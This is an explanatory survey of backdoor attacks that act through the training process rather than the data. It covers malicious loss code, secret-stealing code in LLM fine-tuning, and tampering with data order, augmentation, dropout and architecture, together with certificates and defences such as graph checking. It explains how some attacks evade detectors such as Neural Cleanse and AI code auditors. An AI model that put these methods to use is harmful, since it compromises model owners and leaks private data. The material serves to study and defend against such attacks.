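This example follows from the theorem's assumptions, not from an experiment. Some models might learn the square poorly from so few photographs, but the attacker doesn't need all 250 models. Once 36 of the 160 models voting "stop" switch to "speed limit", the answer changes however the algorithm breaks ties.

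Dividing the data also doesn't protect the models from a shared fault in the code. Levine and Feizi train each model with its own random seed so that the models are less likely to make the same mistakes, which improves the vote. But an altered loss function can teach all of them the same mistake regardless of the seed.

### When a certificate still applies

Some tampering has the same effect as a small amount of data poisoning, and a certificate still covers it. If there is a dataset $D''$ such that

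$$d(D,D'')\le r \quad\text{and}\quad M=A(D''),$$

then the promise applies to $M$, even though the actual run was dishonest. The delivered model is the one that an honest run would have produced from a dataset within the limit.

For example, an attacker might alter the program that reads photographs from disk. Whenever it opens one of ten particular files, it supplies the same altered version of that photograph, with a yellow square and a false label. The substitution happens before the hash assigns photographs to groups, and the attacker changes nothing else in the training. The company therefore gets exactly the model it would have got from a dataset with ten altered photographs. Each alteration counts as two changes, for a total of 20, which a certificate of 34 covers.

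Changes to the stored data and changes made by the code count towards the same limit. If the attacker had also altered five photographs in the stored dataset, that would use 10 of the 34 allowed changes. The reading program could then replace 12 others without exceeding the limit.

Reordering the stored files does not count toward the limit. Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training, so an untampered run on the reordered files produces the same models. The theorem does not cover an attacker's code that shuffles the photographs after the sort.

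The altered loss code in the 250-model example doesn't qualify, because the nearest honest equivalent would be training on a dataset with a triggered copy of each photograph added. That would take 10,000 insertions, far more than 250 models can certify. If the attacker also changes how much weight the loss gives to each example, or edits the model's weights directly, there may be no dataset on which honest training would produce the same model.

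The vote can also tolerate some tampering that doesn't correspond to any dataset, because the last step of the proof requires only a limit on how many models change their votes. If an attacker corrupts 34 of the 250 runs in any way, the result of the 160 to 90 vote is still "stop", provided the other runs and the vote counting are honest. To benefit from this, the company would have to keep the runs separate enough that one attacker couldn't reach them all.

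The defender rarely knows which kind of tampering has occurred. To rely on the exception, the defender needs evidence that the attacker could reach only a certain part of the system and affect only a limited number of examples, and robust training cannot provide that evidence.

A looser version of the exception applies to Anti-Backdoor Learning and decoupling, which have no numerical limit to check. If a corrupted data-reading program replaces photographs before training begins, but the defence itself runs as designed, the result is an ordinary poisoned dataset. The defence may then work about as well as it did in tests on similar attacks.

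### Is this a defect or a limit of scope?

A defender of robust training could fairly reply that none of this is a fault in the algorithms, because their designers excluded attacks on the training process. Huang and colleagues exclude such attacks from the start. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who only poison the data, those who also manipulate the training, and those who modify the finished model's parameters, and they claim to address only the first group.

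This reply is right about the theorem and the experiments. To show a defect in them, an attack would have to produce a poisoned dataset, within the stated limit, on which the algorithm gives a bad model even when run as specified, and an attack on the training process doesn't do that. The reply is also right for a company that collects photographs from strangers but trains on its own machines, with code it has good reason to trust. For that company, robust training deals with poisoned data, as it was designed to, and an attacker who can alter the training process is a separate problem.

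The defence is less convincing when people use it to vouch for a model whose training they did not control. Li and colleagues say it could benefit companies, research institutes and government agencies that train their own models, as well as commercial services such as Amazon's and Google's, which train models for customers. These services control the training and can rely on the defence, but their customers can rely on it only as far as they trust the service to have run it.

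A defence's stated scope can also be narrower than the problem that motivates it. Huang and colleagues observe in their introduction that developers often use "third-party data or servers", and that this introduces new security threats. Those developers include people who rent a server from someone they don't trust, though the defence doesn't protect them from the server's owner. The limit is legitimate, but these developers need to know about it.

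### How much does control of training add?

The formal argument shows that a guarantee can lapse, but not how much an attacker gains from controlling the training. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) tested this by setting both kinds of attacker against the same defender, who inspects and repairs the finished model using a small set of trusted images. Because she doesn't use robust training, the experiment compares the attackers' power but doesn't test the algorithms discussed above.

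The researchers used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. To repair a suspect model, the defender trains a copy on the trusted images. This pushes the copy's internal features away from the original's while keeping its weights close to the original's. Training stops if accuracy falls by more than two percentage points. To detect a backdoor, the defender searches for a pattern that changes the suspect model's answers but not the repaired copy's.

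An attacker who only poisons data faces a trade-off between succeeding and avoiding detection. With five poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the BadNets attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the detector scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of clean and backdoored models. With 20 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, but the detection score rose to 0.80. Adding still more poisoned images made the backdoor harder to repair.

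Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that a poisoner is weak because they control what a model learns but not how its weights encode it. In their Parameter-Controlled Backdoor, the attacker runs the training and so can influence the encoding too. The attacker picks a random subset of the weights, then alternates between training on triggered images with the attacker's label, which updates only the chosen weights, and training on clean images, which updates all the weights. This concentrates the backdoor in a small part of the model. The repair method looks for a good model close to the original, but removing this backdoor would require large changes to the chosen weights.

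They also designed a stronger poisoning attack, the Trigger-Scattering Backdoor, for comparison. Each poisoned image carries one of eight small triggers, and the attacker later puts all eight on the same image. Even if the repair leaves only a weak link between each trigger and the target class, the eight together can still change the model's answer.

The results below are for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, when the defender had trusted images equal to 5% of the training set:

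| Attack | What the attacker controls | Attack success after repair | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six published poisoning attacks | Data | 3% or less | 0.65–0.76 on CIFAR-10, 0.55–1.00 on ImageNet |
| Trigger-Scattering Backdoor | Data | At least 35% | High |
| Parameter-Controlled Backdoor | Whole training process | At least 75% | 0.66 or less |

The gap between 3% and 75% overstates the value of controlling the training. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed the Parameter-Controlled Backdoor to defeat this repair method, whereas the six published attacks were not designed to do so. The Trigger-Scattering Backdoor is a fairer comparison because it was also built to evade the defence. It survived repair much better than the published attacks, although it was easy to detect.

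The trigger may also partly explain the low detection score. The Parameter-Controlled Backdoor used the same kind of adversarially designed trigger as one of the six poisoning attacks, and that attack's detection score was also low, at 0.55 on ImageNet. After repair, however, the poisoning attack succeeded only 1% of the time. Controlling the training therefore seems to have helped the attacker mainly by making the backdoor hard to remove.

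The defender in these tests also had a lot of trusted data, since 5% of ImageNet is about 60,000 correctly labelled images. With 1% of ImageNet, three of the six poisoning attacks still succeeded 20%, 44% and 48% of the time after repair. The repair results come from single runs, and the researchers made the ImageNet models by fine-tuning clean pretrained models on poisoned data. The exact size of the attacker's advantage is therefore uncertain, and it could change with a different repair method.

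## How can altered training code plant a backdoor when the data are clean?

An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the data by altering the code that computes the loss, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did with image and text models. Their attacker never sees the training data or the finished model.

### An attacker who works blind

An attacker might get a harmful change accepted into an open-source project that supplies training code, or compromise a package the project uses, as attackers have already done with ordinary software.

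When writing the change, the attacker knows what the model is for, roughly what its inputs look like and which architectures the victim might use. The attacker needs to know something about the inputs to choose a trigger, since a white pixel would be a poor one for photographs of the Arctic. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker doesn't know the training examples or settings and can't watch the code run.

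In the road-sign example, the altered code would compute one loss on the original batch and another on the mislabelled copies with yellow squares. It returns a combination of the two:

$$\ell_{\text{blind}}=\alpha_0\,\ell_m+\alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*}\;[\,+\,\alpha_2\,\ell_{ev}\,]$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the main task, $\ell_{m^*}$ is the loss on the backdoor task, and the coefficients $\alpha$ set how much each one counts. The optional term $\ell_{ev}$ penalises the model for signs that a particular defence is designed to detect. The altered code can't update the model's weights itself; it only returns a single loss value, which the unaltered code then minimises as usual.

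### Finding the balance during training

If the backdoor's coefficient is too small, the model doesn't learn the trigger, and if it is too large, clean accuracy falls and the owner may notice. Suitable values depend on the data and the model. An attacker who runs the training can try several and keep the best, but a blind attacker can't measure the results or revise the code once the victim is using it.

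The altered code therefore chooses the coefficients during training, with an existing method called the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm. It computes a separate gradient for each loss and looks for the combination with the shortest total gradient:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i\nabla \ell_i\Big\|_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1,\ \ \alpha_i\ge 0$$

A model with two weights shows why the shortest combined gradient is useful. Suppose the gradient of the main loss is $(1,0)$ and that of the backdoor loss is $(-1,3)$, so they pull the first weight in opposite directions. Equal coefficients give a combined gradient of $(0,\,1.5)$. A small step against it lowers the backdoor loss but barely changes the main loss, so the model stops improving at the main task.

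The shortest combination gives the main task a coefficient of 11/13 and the backdoor 2/13, for a combined gradient of $(9/13,\,6/13)$. A small step against this gradient lowers both losses at the same rate. If the shortest combination has zero length, the two tasks conflict so directly that the method can find no small step that lowers both losses.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared this automatic balancing with fixed coefficients on a model that reads two-digit numbers. They gave the model two backdoors, one that makes it add the digits and one that makes it multiply them. With equal coefficients, clean accuracy was 94.5%, and the backdoors worked 93.1% and 94.0% of the time. With automatic balancing, clean accuracy was 96.0%, and the backdoors worked 95.2% and 95.5% of the time. The gain in clean accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, although the paper's text gives it as 3% or more.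 Equal coefficients did fairly well in this test, but a blind attacker could not have known beforehand that they would.

### What the altered code could teach

The experiments covered several kinds of model and trigger. In the table, the honest columns describe models trained with unaltered code.

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Clean accuracy, honest | Clean accuracy, altered | Attack success, honest | Attack success, altered |
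|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Answers "hen" | 65.3% | 65.3% | 0% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern | Answers "hen" | 69.1% | 69.1% | 0% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answers "hen" | 69.1% | 68.9% | 0% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Toy in the scene | Answers "hen" | 69.1% | 68.7% | 0% | 99% |
| Two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Adds or multiplies the digits | 95.8% | 96.0% | 1–10% | 95% |
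| Face counter | One pixel | Identifies one of four people | 87.3% | 86.9% | 4% | 62% |
| Film reviews | A person's name | Rates the review positive | 91.4% | 91.3% | 53% | 98% |

When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network on ImageNet from scratch, its clean accuracy was 65.3% with or without the backdoor. The altered code was active for only part of the run, after the loss had fallen below a set level.

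For the film reviews, the altered code replaced part of each training review with the name of the director Ed Wood and labelled the result positive. The model trained with unaltered code already rated 53% of reviews containing his name positive, presumably because about half of all the reviews were positive. The attack raised that share to 98%. The attacker needs no control over the model's inputs, because a critic who compares a bad film to Ed Wood's work sets off the backdoor by accident.

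The face counter is the most worrying example, because the backdoor turns a harmless model into one that invades people's privacy. It is also the least blind, because the altered code has to identify the people in each training photograph to compute the backdoor loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that it could read the names from the image files or run its own face classifier.

An ordinary training step makes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to find the gradient. On each batch it attacks, the altered code adds one forward pass and two backward passes, which take extra time. It also needs more memory, because the program must keep the intermediate results of each forward pass for the backward pass.

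The code can reduce its computational overhead by acting only late in training or on some of the batches. In one version of the film-review attack, the code changed a tenth of the batches and replaced half the reviews in each. This greatly reduced the overhead, and clean accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% for honest training. A developer who knew exactly how long a run should take might still notice the delay. But hardware and batch size also affect time and memory, and many popular frameworks have no reliable figures for comparison.

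### Why existing defences missed it

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list 18 defences in three groups and tested a representative of each group against a nine-pixel trigger on ImageNet.

Neural Cleanse searches a finished model for a small patch that makes it assign every image to the same class. SentiNet looks for the part of an image that most influenced the model's answer, which in a backdoored model is often the trigger. Both detected the backdoor when the attacker didn't try to hide it. When the attacker added an evasion term to the loss, the smallest patch Neural Cleanse found was larger than the one it found in a clean model, and SentiNet no longer picked out the trigger. The attack still succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when evading Neural Cleanse and 0.3 when evading SentiNet.

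The third defence, gradient shaping, limits the size of each gradient during training and adds random noise, so that a small number of unusual examples can't change the model much. The researchers chose settings strong enough to counter ordinary poisoning of 1% of the data. Even without an evasion term, the blind attack still succeeded 99% of the time, with no loss of clean accuracy. Gradient shaping relies on poisoned examples being rare, but the altered code adds the backdoor loss to every batch.

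The paper claims that the attack can evade any known defence, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov didn't test them all. They argue that the others in each group would fail in similar ways. The attacker also has to anticipate a defence such as Neural Cleanse when writing the evasion term, and can't respond if the victim later uses a different defence.

Another kind of defence may work against some of these backdoors. Certain training methods come with a proof that small changes to an input can't change the finished model's answer. The voting certificate, by contrast, covers changes to the training data. A model with this property would ignore a trigger of one or a few pixels, but the proof doesn't cover triggers such as a toy in the scene or a name in a review.

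### Checking the computation

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence that checks what the program computes during training. As a network processes a batch, the software records every operation between the input and the loss in a computational graph, which it uses to compute the gradient. A backdoor loss requires another pass through the network, which adds operations to the graph.

Under the proposal, an expert builds the graph for honest training, checks it and signs it, and the developers publish the signed copy with the model's code. During training, a separate program compares the graph behind each loss value with the signed one, and the two must match exactly. The program has to compare them at every step, because an attack on only some of the steps can succeed. Counting the loss terms is not enough, because altered code can compute a loss without calling the usual functions.

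The defender doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like to use this check. Whether the trigger is a pixel or a director's name, the attack requires an extra loss, which changes the graph.

The defence assumes that the attacker can alter only the loss code and that the signed graph is genuine. Even if both hold, altered code could escape notice if it influenced the model without changing the graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov know of no efficient way to do this while keeping the model accurate, but they don't prove that none exists. They built a prototype and show how the graph changes under the single-pixel attack, but they don't report detection rates or how much the constant checking would slow training.

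Other attacks on the training process fall outside the check's assumptions. The graph records operations but not the photographs that pass through them, so a corrupted program could swap photographs as it reads them from disk without changing the graph. An attacker with wider access could also disable the check. Requiring an exact match would be too strict for some networks, which legitimately perform different operations on different inputs.

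### When the model's author is the attacker

A signature also protects users only if the signer is trustworthy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, study an attacker who publishes a language model together with the code that defines its architecture. This attacker could sign a graph that includes the attack.

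The victim is an organisation that downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private data containing secrets, such as the keys that give programs access to online services. It uses its own training scripts, prepares its own data and works on a machine with no network connection, but it has to run the model author's code to load the model. It later offers the fine-tuned model as an online service, and the attacker can only send queries and read the replies.

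During fine-tuning, the altered code searches for strings that resemble secrets and trains the model on a second task, reproducing each secret in reply to a particular query. That query is the backdoor's trigger, and the attacker sends it later to extract the organisation's private data. Disconnecting the training machine from the internet doesn't prevent this, because the model contains the secrets when the organisation puts it online.

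Public datasets contain few real secrets, so Li, Zhou and colleagues added artificial ones. These made up about 0.37% of the text, matching the share of sensitive material they had measured in a collection of real emails. The researchers then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on three tasks and counted a secret as stolen only if every character was correct. The attack recovered 98.4% of the secrets from a programming dataset, 99.1% from the emails and all of them from a set of medical questions. Performance on the main task fell by 1% to 3%. An earlier attack that alters a model's starting weights but not its code recovered none.

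The attack also worked on three larger models, with seven or eight billion parameters, although one of them lost 6% of its performance on programming. The recovery rate fell when there was more to memorise. With secrets making up 0.68% of the text, it was 67% for the three-billion-parameter model and 85% for the largest.

Because the secrets were artificial, these results don't show how well the code finds real ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested that separately on 18,302 other emails. The code found 98.9% of the sensitive strings, and about 88% of the strings it flagged were sensitive. Fine-tuning took 13.8% longer than usual and used 0.55% more memory.

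They tried several defences:

- Four tools that scan code for security problems raised no alerts.
- Two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, audited the code 30 times in total and never identified the attack. They described the code as unusual engineering or data maintenance.
- A safety filter on the model's replies stopped 77% of the stolen secrets when they appeared as plain text. After a simple change to their format, it stopped only 6%.
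- A filter that removes odd words from queries had almost no effect, and an automated search for the trigger found nothing.
- Differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any one example, reduced the recovery rate to zero. It also wiped out more than half of the improvement that fine-tuning was meant to bring.

Gradient shaping, which is based on differentially private training, failed completely against the blind attack on ImageNet. The settings differed, but so did what the model had to learn for each attack to work. A secret may occur in a single example, which differentially private training is designed to hide, whereas the blind attack trains the backdoor in every batch. Li, Zhou and colleagues add that malicious model code could detect differentially private training and switch it off.

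They did not test strict isolation of the model code, limits on the operations it may perform, or monitoring of the network's internal activity during training. They say their attack might show up in the computational graph or in the size of the updates to each layer.

### Would a careful reader catch it?

Reading the training code can reveal these attacks. A malicious loss function is easier to find than a backdoor hidden among the millions of numbers in a finished model, because anyone who traces what the code does can find the extra task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that code inspection can reveal attacks like theirs, and Li, Zhou and colleagues accept that manually tracing how data move through their code might expose their attack. Inspection works if someone competent actually reads the code, but the available evidence suggests that developers can't count on this.

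Automated tests are a weak substitute. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined the three most popular code collections for PyTorch, a widely used framework, and found that the tests check only the dimensions of the loss, not its value. They added their attack to a copy of one collection, Hugging Face's transformers library, and the altered copy passed every test. The loss value is hard to test because it can vary with the hardware and random effects in the software.

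Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined 9,129 open-source projects built on TensorFlow and found that 68% had no unit tests, which check individual pieces of code. In projects that did have tests, loss functions were among the parts tested least. This is partly reasonable, because most projects take their loss functions from an established library and expect its maintainers to have tested them. But it means that many projects rely on the same few maintainers.

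Wang and colleagues also looked at 76,105 proposed changes to projects with tests. Only a quarter of the changes updated the tests. Maintainers accepted 83% of those and 74% of the rest, so a missing test rarely kept a change out. These figures don't measure how closely the maintainers read the code.

Accidental bugs give a rough idea of what reviewers miss. Daniel and Michael (2024, *Bugs in LLM Training*) reported an error in gradient accumulation, a common way to save memory by splitting a large batch into smaller ones. The result should match that of the full batch, but it didn't when the texts differed in length. Suppose one small batch has 10 words with an average loss of 2, and another has 90 words with an average loss of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but averaging the two averages gives 1.5.

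Daniel and Michael, who make fine-tuning software, said the error affected everyone who trained such models. They were vendors describing a problem they had fixed, but Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed that the losses did not match in the company's widely used training program. The mistake was in the loss computation, which is also the code a blind attacker would alter.

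Other silent errors, which spoil the result without stopping the program, have reached finished software. *TTrace* (2025) describes a checking tool that found three new ones in the latest stable releases of two libraries for training large models, and Nvidia confirmed all three. According to the paper, engineers catch most such errors during development, and the tool shows that better checks can find some of the rest.

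Checking the model before training would miss most silent errors. *torchtest2* (2026) classified 21 of 27 known such errors as undetectable by a tool that tests only the model, mostly because they were in the surrounding code, such as the training loop or data loader.

A blind attack should be easier to notice than an honest mistake such as a wrongly computed average, because it needs code to create triggered examples and run them through the network. But an attacker, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, can try to make the code look innocent.

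Model code from strangers gets even less scrutiny. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found about 45,000 model repositories on five sharing sites with code that can run when someone loads the model. Such repositories make up under 2% of all models on Hugging Face, the largest site. But Li, Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the site's 60 leading text-generation models, the ones people are most likely to choose, required users to run such code.

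As of October 2025, OpenMMLab was the only one of the five sites whose maintainers reviewed every contribution, and it had just 16 repositories. Hugging Face, which had 2.1 million, automatically scanned uploads for known dangerous patterns. Its verified badges confirm who published a model, but not that anyone has audited the code. None of the sites fully isolated the code while it ran.

The scanners search for stolen passwords, operating system commands and files that run hidden programs. An extra training task needs none of these and uses the same kind of arithmetic as the rest of the model, which helps explain why the four tools tested by Li, Zhou and colleagues raised no alerts. Scanners can also raise many false alarms. When Siddiq and colleagues ran one called Bandit on the Hugging Face code, 78% of its warnings concerned a harmless type of statement that programmers use to check their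 assumptions.

None of these studies measures how often a skilled human reviewer would catch a malicious loss function. Review probably works best when a company writes its own short loss function, and worst when it downloads a new model with thousands of lines of unfamiliar code. Li, Zhou and colleagues recommend that users refuse by default to run model authors' code, which leaves less to review.

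Even a good code review covers only the version the reviewer read. Siddiq and colleagues found that model code often downloads further files without specifying a version, and they warn that an attacker could replace a copy already stored on the user's machine. A company can fix the version of every file in advance, but it then needs evidence that the training run used those files. It might get that evidence by replaying the run.

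## Which other parts of the training process can carry a backdoor?

A company can have clean data and sound loss code and still end up with a backdoored model. Researchers have planted backdoors through the order of the training examples, the software that augments them, the architecture, the stored weights, the compiler and the computer's memory. Other attacks on the training process have no trigger and only make the model worse, so the owner is more likely to notice them in ordinary tests.

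The attacks also differ in how easily a developer can undo them. In the table below, an "honest rerun" means training the same architecture on the same data again, but from new random weights and with trustworthy software and hardware.

| Where the attacker interferes | Can the attacker plant a trigger? | Access needed | Does an honest rerun remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data order | Yes, if the attacker can also repeat and omit examples | Any software or device that delivers the batches | Yes |
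| Augmentation | Yes | The augmentation code | Yes |
| Dropout | The known attacks only degrade the model | The dropout code, and usually the labels | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes | The code or file that defines the model | No |
| Stored weights | Yes | The finished model file | Yes |
| Compiler | Yes | The compiler or the compiled model | Only if the developer also compiles the model honestly |
| Memory | Yes | A way to cause faults in the machine | Yes |

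### The order of the data

Training programs normally shuffle the dataset so that each batch is a random sample. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who controls this step but leaves every photograph and label unchanged. The attack code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage system or the program that draws the samples. Developers rarely check that the sampling is random.

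A model with a single weight shows why order matters. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. One batch has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which pulls the weight towards 1, and another has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$, which pulls it towards −1. If the first batch comes first, the weight moves to 0.1 and then to −0.01. In the opposite order it ends at 0.01. Over a whole epoch of $N$ batches,

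$$\theta_{N+1}=\theta_1-\eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(\theta_1)+\eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)+\dots$$

The first sum is the same in any order. The second depends on which batches came earlier, and an attacker can exploit it.

The simplest attacks only reduce the model's accuracy. Shumailov and colleagues sorted the examples in CIFAR-10 by their loss and rearranged them among the batches. The best test accuracy fell from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%, and the models reached it in the first epoch, while the attack code was still collecting the data. In most later epochs the models did little better than guessing. Changing only the order of the batches, and not their contents, left accuracy at 78% to 80% and changed a news classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

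To plant a backdoor, the attack code works out the gradient that a poisoned batch would produce, then looks for genuine examples that produce a similar one:

$$\min_{X_i\subset X}\big\|\nabla_\theta L(\hat X,\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(X_i,\theta)\big\|$$

Here $\hat X$ is the poisoned batch, which the victim's model never receives, and $X_i$ is a batch of genuine examples from the dataset $X$. This can work because a batch affects the weights only through its gradient. In the road-sign example, well-chosen ordinary photographs with correct labels could move the weights in nearly the same direction as mislabelled photographs of stop signs with yellow squares.

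An approximate match is enough. Shumailov and colleagues compared 300 random batches and used the closest one. Most models learned the trigger after three to five batches chosen this way. An attacker who can't read the victim's weights can train a substitute model on the same batches and use its gradients.

The paper describes its attacks as changes to the order of the data, but the backdoor also requires the attacker to repeat some examples and leave others out. Honest shuffling normally uses every example once per epoch, so a reliable log of which examples went into each batch could reveal the backdoor attack. The log would help less against an attacker who only reorders the examples.

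The backdoor experiments used CIFAR-10 and two large triggers. With a flag-like pattern over the whole image, the attack succeeded 91% of the time when the attacker could read the model's weights and 68% when they could not. Ordinary data poisoning succeeded more than 99% of the time. The 91% and 68% figures are the best results across several batch sizes, and success varied widely with the target class, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 percentage points. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed within about one point of an unattacked model's. With a pattern of nine white lines, the attack succeeded at most 34% and 18% of the time. An unattacked model gave the target answer about 10% of the time by chance.

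These results date from 2021 and don't show that an attacker could use a small, inconspicuous trigger this way. Retraining with truly random shuffling removes the backdoor, because the stored dataset contains nothing harmful.

### Augmentation

Developers often flip, rotate or blur images at random during training so that the model learns from more varied examples. This is called data augmentation, and the code for it often comes from an outside library. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors through such a library in three ways, each starting from a clean dataset.

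Their simplest attack uses an ordinary transformation as the trigger. In the road-sign example, the library would rotate some photographs by 45 degrees and change their labels to "speed limit". The attacker could later set off the backdoor with a rotated photograph. On CIFAR-10, rotation succeeded 100% of the time and clean accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% for a model trained without the attack. Blurring worked equally well, while turning images upside down succeeded 98.7% of the time and lowered accuracy by two points.

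The code has to change labels, and it can reach them because developers commonly write augmentation as a wrapper around the whole dataset. Changing labels may sound suspicious in an augmentation library, although CutMix, a legitimate technique, changes them when it combines parts of two images. Rance and colleagues also used CutMix as a trigger, with a success rate above 99% on CIFAR-10.

The second attack hides the backdoor in a neural network that generates new training images. When this generator receives a handwritten 1, it sometimes produces a 0 with a trigger pattern, but the image keeps the label "1". The classifier learns to classify a 0 with the trigger as a 1. Rance and colleagues call this a clean-label attack because the code never changes a label, although the label no longer fits the image.

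This backdoor is in the generator's weights, so reading the library's code would not reveal it, but looking at the generated images or running an accuracy test could. In the best run on handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time, but clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. On a set of characters from many alphabets, clean accuracy fell by 31 to 58 percentage points. An owner who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would probably reject these models.

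The third attack uses AugMix, which blends several transformed versions of an image in random proportions. The altered code chooses the proportions so that the gradient of the augmented batch resembles that of a poisoned one. This is similar to the data-order attack, but because the proportions are continuous, the code can adjust them step by step instead of picking the best of many random batches. Every image it produces is one that the genuine AugMix could have produced, and every label is correct.

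Ten manipulated batches planted the backdoor in a model that had trained normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. With batches of 128 images, the backdoor worked 95.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.1%. The search adjusted each batch 200 times, which took a noticeable amount of time, and someone reading the code carefully could find the search.

This success rate is 4.7 percentage points above the best result for data order, but the experiments used different networks. Rance and colleagues also gave the attacker's substitute model the same architecture as the victim's, which probably helped the attack. The result does not independently confirm the earlier attack, because Zhao and Shumailov worked on both papers.

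All three backdoors disappear if the developer retrains with an uncompromised library. To find them, a developer has to examine both the augmented images and the code that produces them. Examining the images alone would not be enough to find the AugMix backdoor.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step, which makes a network less likely to memorise its training examples. After training, all the units stay on. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) describes an attacker who chooses which units to switch off. The attacker must switch off the usual number and can't alter any other values, so each step looks like ordinary dropout.

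None of their attacks plants a trigger. One always switches off the most active units, which prevents the model from learning. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% to 10.5%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Another switches off everything the layer receives from images of one class, so the finished model almost never predicts that class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the model recognised none of the apples, but overall accuracy fell only from 60.9% to 59.7%.

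A subtler attack makes the model predict one class too often. It switches off a tenth of the layer's units for nearly every training image and trains them on only a few images of that class. These units become biased towards the class, and they are all switched on when the finished model is used. In a test on CIFAR-10, ten images in a single early epoch were enough to create the bias.

On CIFAR-100, this attack reduced the precision of the apple class from 81.7% to 47.1%, so more than half of the images that the model labeled as apples were something else. Overall accuracy was 61.2%, slightly higher than the honest average. If a company used such a model to block offensive images, the same kind of bias could make it label many of them harmless.

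Yuan and colleagues compare the best attacked run with the average of five honest runs, which favours the attacker. They argue that an attacker can train several times and keep the best result. A cloud provider could do that, but someone who only supplies a corrupted dropout library could not.

The targeted attacks need the true label of each training image. A version without labels groups similar images and uses one group to create the bias, but the attacker can't choose which class it affects. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that in their implementation, the attacker needs to do about as much as someone who modifies the training framework.

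This damage is easier to find than a backdoor because it affects ordinary inputs. Overall accuracy might not reveal the large changes, but checking each class's precision and recall (the share of its images that the model recognises) on clean test images would. It is harder to prove that someone caused the damage deliberately, since ordinary dropout could in principle have switched off the same units by chance. Verifiable random numbers would make such tampering easier to detect, and retraining without it removes its effects.

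### Architecture

An architecture can contain a backdoor before the model is trained. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who publishes code for a network with an extra connection from the input image to a layer near the end. The backdoor would remain even if a developer deleted the published weights and retrained the network from random ones on clean data.

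Suppose the ordinary part of the network turns an image $x$ into features $h_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The altered network computes

$$\tilde h_\theta(x)=h_\theta(x)+g(x)$$

The extra term $g(x)$ is a fixed calculation with no trainable weights. It gives zero for ordinary images and very large numbers for images with the trigger. On clean training data, the altered network therefore has the same outputs, losses and gradients as an unaltered one, and training does not correct for $g$. Random starting weights don't remove the backdoor either, because they replace $\theta$ and leave $g$ unchanged. On an image with the trigger, the large numbers overwhelm the features and the model gives a wrong answer.

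This works only if the detector rarely reacts to ordinary images, because training can cancel the effect of one that reacts to them often. Bober-Irizar and colleagues first used a small white patch as the trigger, but ordinary photographs often contain white areas. Their improved detector responds to very light and very dark pixels in the same tiny region, as in a small checkerboard. They also used a program to search for backdoored architectures. The ones it found had little effect on the model's answers, and fine-tuning removed the backdoors within a few epochs.

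The researchers compared their attack with BadNets, which poisons the data, and with Hong, Carlini and Kurakin's *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which directly changes the weights of a finished model. In this comparison, the attacker succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so low accuracy on triggered images means a strong attack.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger | After fine-tuning on new data | After retraining from scratch |
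|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% | Fades slowly | Gone |
| Direct weight edits | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one epoch | Gone |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | Remains | Remains |

The accuracy figures are for CIFAR-10, and each comes from the best of 50 models, since an attacker who controls the training can choose which one to publish. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker's model recognised German road signs and the user adapted it to Belgian ones. In the retraining test, the user reset all the weights and trained the model on photographs of twelve celebrities. The trigger then reduced accuracy to roughly an eighth of its normal level, about the level of random guessing.

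In one example, the retrained model identified every face with the trigger as Will Smith. The attacker can choose the trigger and make the model fail, but can't choose which wrong answer it gives, because the final layers treat all classes alike until training gives them different weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues say that targeted attacks would need several triggers or an architecture that treats the classes differently from the start.

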